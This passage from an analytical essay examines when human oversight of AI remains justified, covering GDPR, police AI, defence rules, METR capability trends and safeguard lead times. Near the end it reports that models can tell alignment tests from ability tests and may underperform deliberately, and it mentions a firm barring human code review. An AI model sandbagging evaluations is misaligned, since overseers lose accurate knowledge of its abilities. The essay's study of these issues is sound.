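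The right applies however accurate the system is, so a lender whose model never misjudged a borrower would still need an exception. The EU's 1995 data protection directive contained a similar rule, long before today's AI existed. The right gives people access to someone who can listen to their circumstances and change the outcome. Part of its value depends on error, because people who contest a decision often hope to show that it was wrong. But they can also contest the criteria. If a model correctly predicts that people who have recently moved house are more likely to miss payments, an applicant could accept the prediction and still object to being judged by it.

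Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside it. This weakens the rule by giving organisations an incentive to put a person at the end of an automated process and call the result a human decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even if a bank employee merely passes the score along.

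In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as part of its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa objected that the change would make automated decisions easier, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that it would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. Member states largely agreed with the critics. A compromise text kept the prohibition and its limited exemptions, according to the Council of the EU's April working note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Barczentewicz (2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* that the May version also restored the wording "right not to be subject".

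One part of the Commission's idea survived in an explanatory recital, which rejects a strict reading of the exception for automated decisions that are "necessary" for a contract. On that reading, automation is never necessary if a human could have made the same decision. People would then stay involved because they are capable, regardless of what the AI can do, which is the opposite of need-based oversight. Under the recital, a lender could rely on the exception even if a loan officer could have decided the case. The human step would then come after the decision instead of before it, and only for applicants who ask. Barczentewicz, who wanted looser rules, regretted that the clarification was no longer in the binding text.

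The change is not yet law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council agreed its negotiating position on the whole package in October 2026, but that talks could not begin until the European Parliament had settled its own.

### Is human review of general-purpose AI possible?

Both articles assume that a person can usefully review what an AI produces. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that this assumption is incoherent for many uses of general-purpose AI. They study policing, where forces are considering using language models to draft reports, summarise intelligence and sort incoming cases.

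Relins and Birks think review can work for older, narrow systems. A face-matching tool gives a score, and developers have measured how often such scores are wrong. The officer can decide whether the result makes sense without redoing the matching, by adding what the tool lacks, such as the knowledge that the suspect was in hospital that day. A language model that summarises a case file takes over the officer's own analysis instead. To find a mistake in the summary, she must already know the right analysis, which makes the summary redundant, or work it out from the file, which is the job the force bought the software to do. If she does neither, she approves the summary without having checked it. Relins and Birks conclude that a force can have the promised time savings only to the extent that it relaxes oversight.

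The argument is strong for omissions and slanted framing, which only someone who reads the file will notice. For example, a summary could leave out a witness who gave the suspect an alibi, and every sentence in it could still be true. Relins and Birks add that people cannot judge a model's summary by how well it reads, because models write fluently whether or not they are right.

It is weaker for false statements, which can be much quicker to check than to avoid. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst needs 60 minutes to read and summarise a file. A model produces a summary of 20 statements, each with a page reference. Reading the summary takes 5 minutes, and looking up every reference takes another 10. The force also has an analyst redo one file in 20 from scratch, which adds an average of 3 minutes per file. The total is 18 minutes instead of 60. This procedure catches most invented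 facts and lets the force estimate how often summaries leave out something important. It will not find an alibi missing from the summary of any of the 19 files that nobody redid. This kind of review is useful and takes less time than repeating the work, but it protects the force's average performance better than it protects a particular suspect.

Relins and Birks also dismiss the officer's outside knowledge too quickly. An officer who remembers that the suspect was in hospital can object to a written summary as well as a face match, without redoing either. This helps only when she knows something relevant, so it can't replace checking the file.

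Their main recommendation is to pause operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers have methods and findings good enough to describe how it behaves in specific police tasks. Because the pause depends on present ignorance about errors, evidence of reliability would end it. They want the evidence before deployment because sunk costs and staff dependence make it hard for an organisation to withdraw a tool afterwards.

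They also observe that many governance frameworks reserve close scrutiny for "high-stakes" uses, but the stakes of a document can change as it moves through an organisation. For example, an incident summary looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether to escalate a concern about a vulnerable person. This matters for the AI Act because a law that attaches oversight to listed uses can miss a tool whose output later influences one of them.

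### Workplace rules: releasing the human

Most people who work with AI do so under rules their employers wrote, or under none. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners, in fields from banking to defence, in March and April 2026 for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*. Nearly all said the default was to keep a human "in the loop", directly controlling or approving what the AI does. Many also expected a move to "on the loop", where the human watches and can intervene. The researchers chose interviewees for variety, so the study shows the range of reasons more reliably than how common each one is.

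A consultant on underwater robots for the energy industry was the most open about this plan. He wants humans in the loop at the start, and once confidence in the system has grown, "we can see how we can incrementally release the human". This oversight is need-based and fails the "tomorrow" test by design, which may be perfectly reasonable for a robot that inspects pipelines. Releasing the human gradually is also better than doing it abruptly, if each step depends on evidence. The same consultant recalled engineers who grew confident enough to extend a vehicle's autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle went off course after its third obstacle and triggered its emergency shutdown.

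Other interviewees worked under constraints that would remain even if the AI improved. An engineering lead at a retail bank said that company policy requires a human in the loop for every AI system. The policy would apply even to a flawless model, though the bank could change it. The digital lead at a national government's online services had built a restriction into the technology so that the language model never receives citizens' raw personal data. That restriction does not depend on the model being weak. About 94% of the development staff there used generative AI daily while the organisation was still writing its policies.

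An architect of defence surveillance systems described the firmest rule, a national law in his country that makes a human responsible for lethal decisions. He said this law, not the technology, was holding back full autonomy, and he expected it to change rapidly in an active conflict. The reason for the rule, that someone must answer for a killing, would be just as good in wartime, but the rule would still go because waiting for a human would be too great a disadvantage.

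An architect of driver-assistance systems thought human review was currently the main way to establish trust, and he expected AI to take over much of the routine checking. He predicted that AI would continue to need people to decide what the product should be, which is the novel part of the work, but he described no policy that reserves this decision for people.

### Anthropic's two limits and the Pentagon

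In February 2026 Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, that its AI suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, states that the company would keep two limits, on fully autonomous weapons and on mass domestic surveillance. The reasons for one limit would remain valid much longer than the reasons for the other.

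Fully autonomous weapons select and engage targets with no human involvement. Amodei did not oppose them in principle. He wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that today's AI is "simply not reliable enough" and would endanger soldiers and civilians. Anthropic had offered to help the department make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. He also argued that without proper oversight these weapons could not be trusted to show the critical judgment of trained troops, and that they need guardrails "which don't exist today".

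Most of Amodei's argument depends on AI making mistakes. If AI became reliable enough and someone built the guardrails, the weapons would be acceptable under his argument. He presented oversight as a way to make up for missing judgment, so a machine that had the judgment would need less oversight, although his remark could also mean that humans should keep supervising the weapons however well they perform. He did not claim that a human must answer for each death, which is the principle behind the law that the defence architect described.

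The limit on domestic surveillance is a response to AI's capabilities rather than its mistakes. Amodei called mass surveillance of Americans by AI incompatible with democratic values. He noted that under current law the government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless on its own, but powerful AI can assemble them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, automatically and at massive scale.

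Until recently, there were too few analysts to do this, which is another example of practical obscurity. Suppose an analyst needs one working day to build a profile of one person from purchased data. Ten thousand analysts working 250 days a year could then profile 2.5 million people, less than 1% of the US population. A model that does the same job in minutes removes that limit. A poor model would also lead to innocent people being accused, which is another reason to object to it. But fixing its errors would not answer Amodei's objection, because more accurate profiles make the surveillance more complete.

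A human reviewer would not solve the problem of mass surveillance either, because the government would still be watching everyone even if a person approved every profile. Anthropic's limit therefore bars the use itself rather than requiring human review. Amodei wrote that neither use should be in the contracts "now", which leaves room to revisit both. He suggested that the law on surveillance had yet to catch up, so new legislation would be more of a reason to reconsider that limit than better AI would.

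The department has a serious argument. Elected governments and courts decide what is lawful, and nobody voted for Anthropic. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only the right not to supply a product for these two uses, and said Anthropic would help with a smooth transition to another supplier if the department preferred one.

The department had threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, label it a "supply chain risk", and use the Defense Production Act to force the removal of the limits. The day after the statement, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. Anthropic challenged the label in court. The company had kept both limits, but they applied only to its products. A department that can buy a similar model elsewhere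 can avoid such limits, whatever the supplier's reason for setting them.

### What the military requires of itself

The 2023 version of the department's own rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive allows weapons that select and engage targets on their own, provided they pass realistic testing. It does not require a human to approve each strike, although people often read it that way. Senior officials must review most new types before development and again before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The people who authorise or operate the weapons must also follow the law of war.

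The directive requires human judgment for accurate and inaccurate weapons alike, but the amount considered "appropriate" can shrink as the weapons improve. Its stated purpose is to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks, which supports less human involvement as failures become rarer. Commanders would still have a duty to follow the law of war, because that duty concerns accountability.

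In November 2026 the United States and China appeared to go further. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The word "always" would mean keeping people involved however accurate AI becomes. But without a published text, officials can still disagree about which decisions count as military and whether pressing a start button counts as involvement.

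### Which reasons last?

The rules fall into a rough order once we sort them by their reasons instead of by who wrote them.

| Rule | Human step | Still required if the AI is reliable? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater robots | Human in the loop at first | No | Error |
| Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons | Human involved in selecting and engaging targets | Not once guardrails also exist | Error |
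| AI Act, biometric matches | Two people verify each match | Yes, with exemptions | Error |
| AI Act, other high-risk uses | Someone can override or stop the system | Yes, but perhaps less of it | Error, some rights |
| Directive 3000.09 | "Appropriate" human judgment over force | Yes, but perhaps less of it | Error, accountability |
| National law on lethal decisions | A human is responsible | Yes | Accountability |
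| GDPR Article 22 | A person decides, or reviews on request | Yes, with exceptions | Rights |
| Anthropic's limit on surveillance | None, because the limit bars the use | Yes | Rights, legitimacy |

AI error is the least durable reason to keep people involved. It can still apply when a system scores well on benchmarks, because a rare mistake may be catastrophic. The driver-assistance architect aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours, and he said his field did not yet have the tools to demonstrate trustworthiness. But anyone who defends a human step only because AI makes mistakes has accepted that enough evidence of reliability should end it. That evidence will put the most pressure on human steps in medicine and driving.

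Accountability is a longer-lasting reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't always require a human in the decision. A society can hold a company liable for what its AI does without having an employee approve every output, much as it holds a manufacturer liable for faulty brakes. Accountability supports requiring human approval mainly where people think an individual must answer for the decision, as with killing. It also requires that the individual could have known better. If Relins and Birks are right about omissions, an officer who signs a summary she could not realistically check takes the blame without having had any control.

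Legitimacy concerns who has the authority to decide. A model that perfectly predicted which sentence would best prevent reoffending would still not be a judge. Because accuracy alone does not confer authority, legitimacy remains a reason to keep people involved even as AI improves. That could change if people granted authority to machines, through legislation or by growing used to machines making decisions. Of the texts here, only Amodei's passage on surveillance relies heavily on anything like legitimacy, and it concerns what a democratic government may do with AI more than who should make a given decision.

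Rights are probably the most durable reason in this group, because they belong to people outside the organisation that would save money by dropping the human step. A loan applicant who asks for a human review and doesn't get one knows it and has grounds to complain, whereas customers might never find out if the bank stopped having people check its internal AI systems. Rights are not absolute, since a borrower can consent to an automated decision and legislators can widen the exceptions, as the Commission tried to do.

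## How quickly can a weakness disappear, and how much warning is there?

Oversight that exists because an AI makes mistakes lasts only while it keeps making them. An employer or regulator who relies on this oversight needs to know how fast the mistakes will become rare and how early somebody will notice. Steady improvement can still surprise people because most people see only the AI's finished work, which can go from usually wrong to usually right while the underlying skill barely changes.

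### Small gains over a long task

Suppose a task has 100 steps and any wrong step ruins it. If an AI gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^100.

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Tasks in every 100 that need a person | Task length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 13% | 87 | 34 steps |
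| 99.5% | 61% | 39 | 138 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 10 | 693 steps |

Reliability per step rises by less than two percentage points between the top and bottom rows, which would hardly show on a chart, but the number of tasks that staff have to rescue falls from 87 to 10 in every 100. If the error rate keeps halving at regular intervals, the length of task that the AI can manage keeps doubling.

The AI may not need to get better at the individual steps. An agent that gets 98% of steps right, but catches and fixes three quarters of its mistakes, has an effective error rate of 0.5% and performs like the middle row. A developer might achieve that with better software around the model, such as a routine that makes it test its work. Real tasks are less regular, since some steps are much harder than others and many mistakes do no damage.

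The same arithmetic was behind a dispute in 2022 and 2023 over "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) listed skills, such as multi-digit arithmetic, that larger models had and small ones lacked, and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. If a test gives credit only when every digit is right, a model scores near zero until it gets nearly every digit right. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the same models' scores rose smoothly with model size.

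That dispute is over, but it still has a practical lesson for oversight. Developers can see a change coming if they track partial credit on unfinished tasks. An employer who records only whether the AI finished the job gets no such warning, even though whether the employer still needs a person depends on whether the AI can finish it.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of progress on long tasks. It is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. It runs each model six times on every task, then fits a curve that relates success to task length:

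log(chance of success ÷ chance of failure) = a − b × log₂(human time)

The number a stands for the model's ability, and b for how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model is as likely to succeed as to fail.

GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes and GPT-5's was about two hours and 17 minutes. In November 2026 METR updated its chart with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. A 40-hour week would be roughly four doublings of GPT-5's horizon in the 15 months since METR added that model, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

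Estimates of the doubling time have shortened. In March 2025 METR estimated it at about seven months for the period since 2019. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites METR's later figures from a larger set of tasks, which are 196 days over 2019–2025 but 131 days since 2023 (95% confidence interval 107 to 161 days). Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. Four months is therefore a reasonable round number for recent software tasks.

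A week-long horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee for a week. METR times people who know little about the project beforehand, so they work more like new contractors than experienced staff. The tasks in the main set also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can score. Of the tasks in that set that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could not tell from the time horizon alone which tasks still needed a person.

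The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The evidence is weakest for long tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set in January, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest.

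A tenfold increase in the length of tasks AI can do may also not always reflect the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a model improved steadily, the length of the tasks it could do would seem to rise quickly through the easier range, and the same could happen again with longer tasks.

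Models can also outgrow the tasks used to measure them. On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to the chart, but warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June it could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's horizon, though it judged the model to be roughly on trend. The most prominent public gauge of AI ability therefore gave only rough readings of the strongest models for about six months, until the longer tasks arrived on 20 November. If horizons double every four months, that is long enough for them to triple.

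### Jumps ahead of the trend

A trend is useful for planning only if new models stay near it. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. A safeguard timed to the general trend could therefore have come about seven months too late to protect against the model exploiting flaws, though perhaps in time for its ability to find them.

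Forecasting has changed almost as fast. Metaculus compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in the spring, but 20 points a year before that. Bots cannot do well by memorising past answers, because nobody knows the answers when the questions are set. A company that kept human forecasters because they were clearly better had about a year before that reason disappeared.

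The sharpest recent break in trend is in pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. According to the fitted lines, it fell more in the nine months after the break (about 0.12) than in the three years before it (about 0.07).

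Some of this may come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that the sample was small and that OpenAI might not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into pieces. LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research at once. If so, the steep part reflects OpenAI catching up and need not continue. But outsiders learned of the break nine months after it happened, and capabilities can outgrow a safeguard through a one-time jump as easily as through a lasting acceleration.

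Loss is also an unreliable warning by itself. Mowshowitz pointed out that it barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Over that period, models went from completing tasks of a few minutes to tasks of hours, mostly because of later stages of training. In 2026 the mismatch went the other way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reported that two broad indices of ability showed no break to match the one in loss. To explain this, METR researchers hypothesized that models differ in how well they use additional output.

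### Where people are still needed

Results on real work are less dramatic. Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks that its own staff do, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so having them check their own work would not have solved the problem.

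The models' pass rate was zero, but they earned most of the available marks, with GPT-6.2 Astra averaging 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. Three weeks earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported 65% for the leading models at the time, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model gained about 17 points and OpenAI's gained none. This is the pattern from the emergent-abilities dispute, in which partial credit rises for some time before the pass rate does.

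OpenAI's records of its own research show a similar gap between benchmarks and daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents perform on tasks from the company's staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gave the main figures, which count only tasks completed without human help:

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
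|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves a model to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used these data to argue that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. He estimated that extrapolating from benchmarks gives the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. He also found that the gap was growing.

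Naam gives strong evidence of how good AI is now. The 12-minute figure shows that agents often fail on short tasks too. If agents made mistakes at a constant rate per step, as in the 100-step example, an agent that completed about half of its three-hour tasks would complete 80% of its one-hour tasks. OpenAI's agents reach 80% only on much shorter tasks, so they must often fail for reasons other than length, perhaps because they lack context that a colleague would have. People will therefore stay involved in ordinary work for longer than the METR chart suggests.

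Naam's evidence is less reassuring about how long the weakness will last. In seven months, the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks that needed a person fell from 87% to 65%. That is slower than the forecasts he criticises, but fast for a company that has to redesign its supervision. Staff may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, in which case the figures understate the gain. In September, OpenAI announced in an earlier report with the same title that it had achieved an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction. People at OpenAI still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

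METR also found models weakest at this kind of judgment. The November update from Kinniment and colleagues included tasks without a clear right answer, including a novel one in which models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This is probably partly because developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is harder when nobody can quickly check the answer. Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Even this weakness may be shrinking on a scale of about a year, though METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain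 hard to establish.

Puzzle tests built around novelty have a similar history. François Chollet designed ARC-AGI so that each puzzle follows a rule the solver has not met before. In 2024 GPT-4o scored 5% on it. That December OpenAI's o3 scored 76%, and 88% with far more computing power. The organisers have since issued harder versions. The third, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, and leading models scored below 1% at launch. That showed a real weakness at the time, but the rapid gains on the original test are a reason not to assume it will last. Epoch AI found, however, that when reasoning models arrived in 2024, progress sped up on three of four measures but not on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

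### Learning on the job, and the distant forecasts

In an influential 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI lacks people's ability to learn on the job. Employees are valuable mainly because they learn how a workplace operates, study their own failures and pick up small improvements, so they are far more useful after six months than on their first day. A language model starts each session much as it started the last one. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one attempt and giving written notes to the next, who has never played. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes were. He expected that AI would not learn on the job as easily as people do until about 2032.

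If Patel was right, a lot of human involvement depends on this weakness. Someone who knows the customers and the history of a project has to keep supplying that knowledge to the AI, and so sees what it is doing. Anthropic's staff mentioned the same gap in February 2026, saying that Opus 4.6 lacked the knowledge of the organisation needed to set priorities.

In November 2026 Patel shortened his forecast for superintelligence, which earlier that year he would have put at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he wrote that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics. AI that is good at research could help to develop the missing ability to learn on the job, so forecasters can no longer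 assume that this ability will arrive at the pace of human research. The progress in mathematics is not direct evidence that models can learn on the job, since a mathematician needs little knowledge of any particular workplace.

Many experts still give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) answered 2047. The institute polled them in April and May, before most of the year's results. But in a debate among AI researchers that Patel published in late November, Ege Erdil still gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence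 explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

These forecasts are less reassuring than they seem for anyone who relies on a particular weakness. A forecast of when AI will master *every* occupation depends on the last one it masters. AI could become excellent at reviewing contracts in 2027 and still not reach the milestone until 2050 because of some other profession. A law firm that relies on its model's trouble with unusual clauses therefore needs a forecast for that specific skill.

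### Four dates

"When will AI be able to do this?" can refer to four different dates:

- **Existence.** A developer has a model that can do the task, often before anyone outside the company knows of it. Anthropic was using its unreleased Model 2 heavily inside the company in August 2026.
- **Measurement.** Somebody tests the ability well enough to recognise it. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model and does not test every release.
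- **Adoption.** Organisations start to use the ability in their work. This can take years where they have to reorganise first. Hong and colleagues noted that AI's economic impact appears to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores.
- **Rules.** Lawmakers or managers change what they require. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but the human-oversight duty for hiring software will not apply until December 2027.

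People's warning is mostly the time between when a model is measured and when it is adopted. Anthropic deliberately lengthened this period for Mythos Preview. The company had the model by April 2026, METR put it on the public chart in May, and Epoch AI's review of its hacking ability came out in June, while access was still limited. Most organisations get similar protection by accident because they adopt models slowly. An AI company's own research has much less protection because its staff can use a new model as soon as it works.

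Measurements can also be late or wrong. In November 2026, a study in METR's *Notes* found that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish alignment tests from ability tests, often because the test environment looked fake. If a model can also infer that a low score would benefit it, it may underperform deliberately, leading testers to record a weakness it doesn't have.

### Working out the margin

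Safeguard lead time is the time between seeing that a safeguard is needed and having it work. Suppose this lead time is nine months, the developer tests its model for a dangerous ability every three months, and that ability doubles every four months. In the worst case, the ability passes the warning level the day after a test. The developer finds out three months later and needs nine more months to respond. The ability doubles three times in those twelve months, so it is eight times the warning level when the safeguard starts to work.

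The general formula is:

growth before the safeguard works = 2^((test interval + lead time + jump) ÷ doubling time)

The jump is how far ahead of the trend a new model is, measured in months of normal progress. A seven-month jump, like the one Epoch AI found in Mythos Preview's exploitation ability, brings the total to 19 months of progress, and ability grows about 27-fold.

To have the safeguard ready in time, a developer must set the warning level that far below the dangerous level. For illustration, the last column of the table uses a dangerous level of 40 hours, meaning that a model can do tasks that take a skilled person that long.

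| Scenario | Growth before the safeguard works | Warning level needed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 8-fold | 5 hours |
| With a seven-month jump | 27-fold | 1.5 hours |
| Ability doubles every 3.6 months | 10-fold | 4 hours |
| Ability doubles every 7 months | 3.3-fold | 12 hours |
| Tests every month | 5.7-fold | 7 hours |
| Lead time of 3 months | 2.8-fold | 14 hours |

Testing more often can save at most the three months between tests. A developer can save up to nine months by shortening the lead time, which means building the safeguard before a test shows it is needed. A warning level of 1.5 hours has the drawback of early alarms. GPT-5 would have triggered it in 2025, long before the assumed danger, and a company that gets many such alarms may stop taking them seriously.

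The calculation leaves out several things, most seriously that the doubling time may change. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and Mowshowitz reported the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time fell to two months, the increase in the basic case would be 64-fold instead of 8-fold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why the speedup might compound. Progress depends on computing power for training and experiments as well as on researchers' work, so to double the overall pace through better software alone, AI would have to multiply researchers' output by perhaps four to nine. Sustaining that pace takes even more as the easy ideas run out, so Cotra put the present figure at very roughly ten. A better model could then speed up the researchers again. Cotra's simplest extrapolation leads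 to superintelligence within a year.

A less alarming reading is that each company speeds up once. In a later entry in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger nostalgebraist argued that OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Before and after its speedup, each company's trend was close to a straight line. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, so they may not explain Anthropic's. If this is right, planners should allow for occasional jumps but need not assume that the doubling time will keep shrinking. METR attributed most of Anthropic's speedup to AI assistance, but outsiders cannot properly weigh the two explanations while the main evidence for METR's remains redacted.

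The formula also represents ability as a single number, with a higher number meaning more danger. A model that can do tasks eight times as long may be no better at the one step an attack requires, or it may have just become able to do it. Its ability on messy work could be far below the benchmark figure, as Naam's comparison shows, which would leave more time than the table suggests. Testing errors leave less time, because if a test misses the ability, the real interval lasts until a later test catches it.

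Lead time is also uncertain, because it lasts until the safeguard works. Anthropic's weapons filters were officially in place for 11 months while switched off for its contractors' conversations. A safeguard designed for the model at the warning level also may not work against one eight times as capable.

Finally, the formula assumes that developers will keep advancing whether or not the safeguard is ready, but they could choose to wait. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. A safeguard that took a long time to build would then delay the company's progress rather than endanger everyone else. In Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan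 (2026) published the company's loss curve and welcomed work on shared measures, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a company could stay under the limit while its models lost the weakness that others were relying on.

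## What happened to human checking in software and mathematics as AI caught up?

In software and mathematics, AI has already lost much of the weakness that kept people involved, so the two fields are rough natural experiments. Some checking used to happen as part of the work itself, because anyone who writes a program or finds a proof has to understand it along the way. People also checked deliberately. Programmers read each other's changes and ran automated tests, and mathematicians refereed papers before journals published them.

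### From writing code to approving it

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code as a "pull request", which colleagues can comment on and approve before someone merges it into the main version. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account of how the company uses its models to develop new ones. The share had been in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

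Engineers also had to correct the agent less often. Anthropic sorts coding sessions by difficulty, and the hardest are open-ended problems where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude succeeded at 76% of these without correction in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. When a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to find the single debugging setting responsible, a task that would normally have taken an engineer two or three days. The 76% may be too high, because a Claude model judged the sessions and Epoch AI found that models tend to prefer their own output. But that bias would not easily explain so large a rise.

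As Claude took over writing code, Anthropic's engineers moved to directing and reviewing its work. Claude then produced code faster than they could read it, and Anthropic reported that human review had become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they merge. Anthropic tested this reviewer on the changes behind past claude.ai incidents and estimated that it would have caught about a third of the bugs, all of which its engineers had missed. But the test left out bugs that people catch and Claude would miss, so it can't show that AI review is good enough to replace human review.

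Some developers have replaced human code review. StrongDM, a software company, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a debate between people who see human review as the obstacle to AI's promised productivity and people who want humans accountable at every step.

### One company's reviewers

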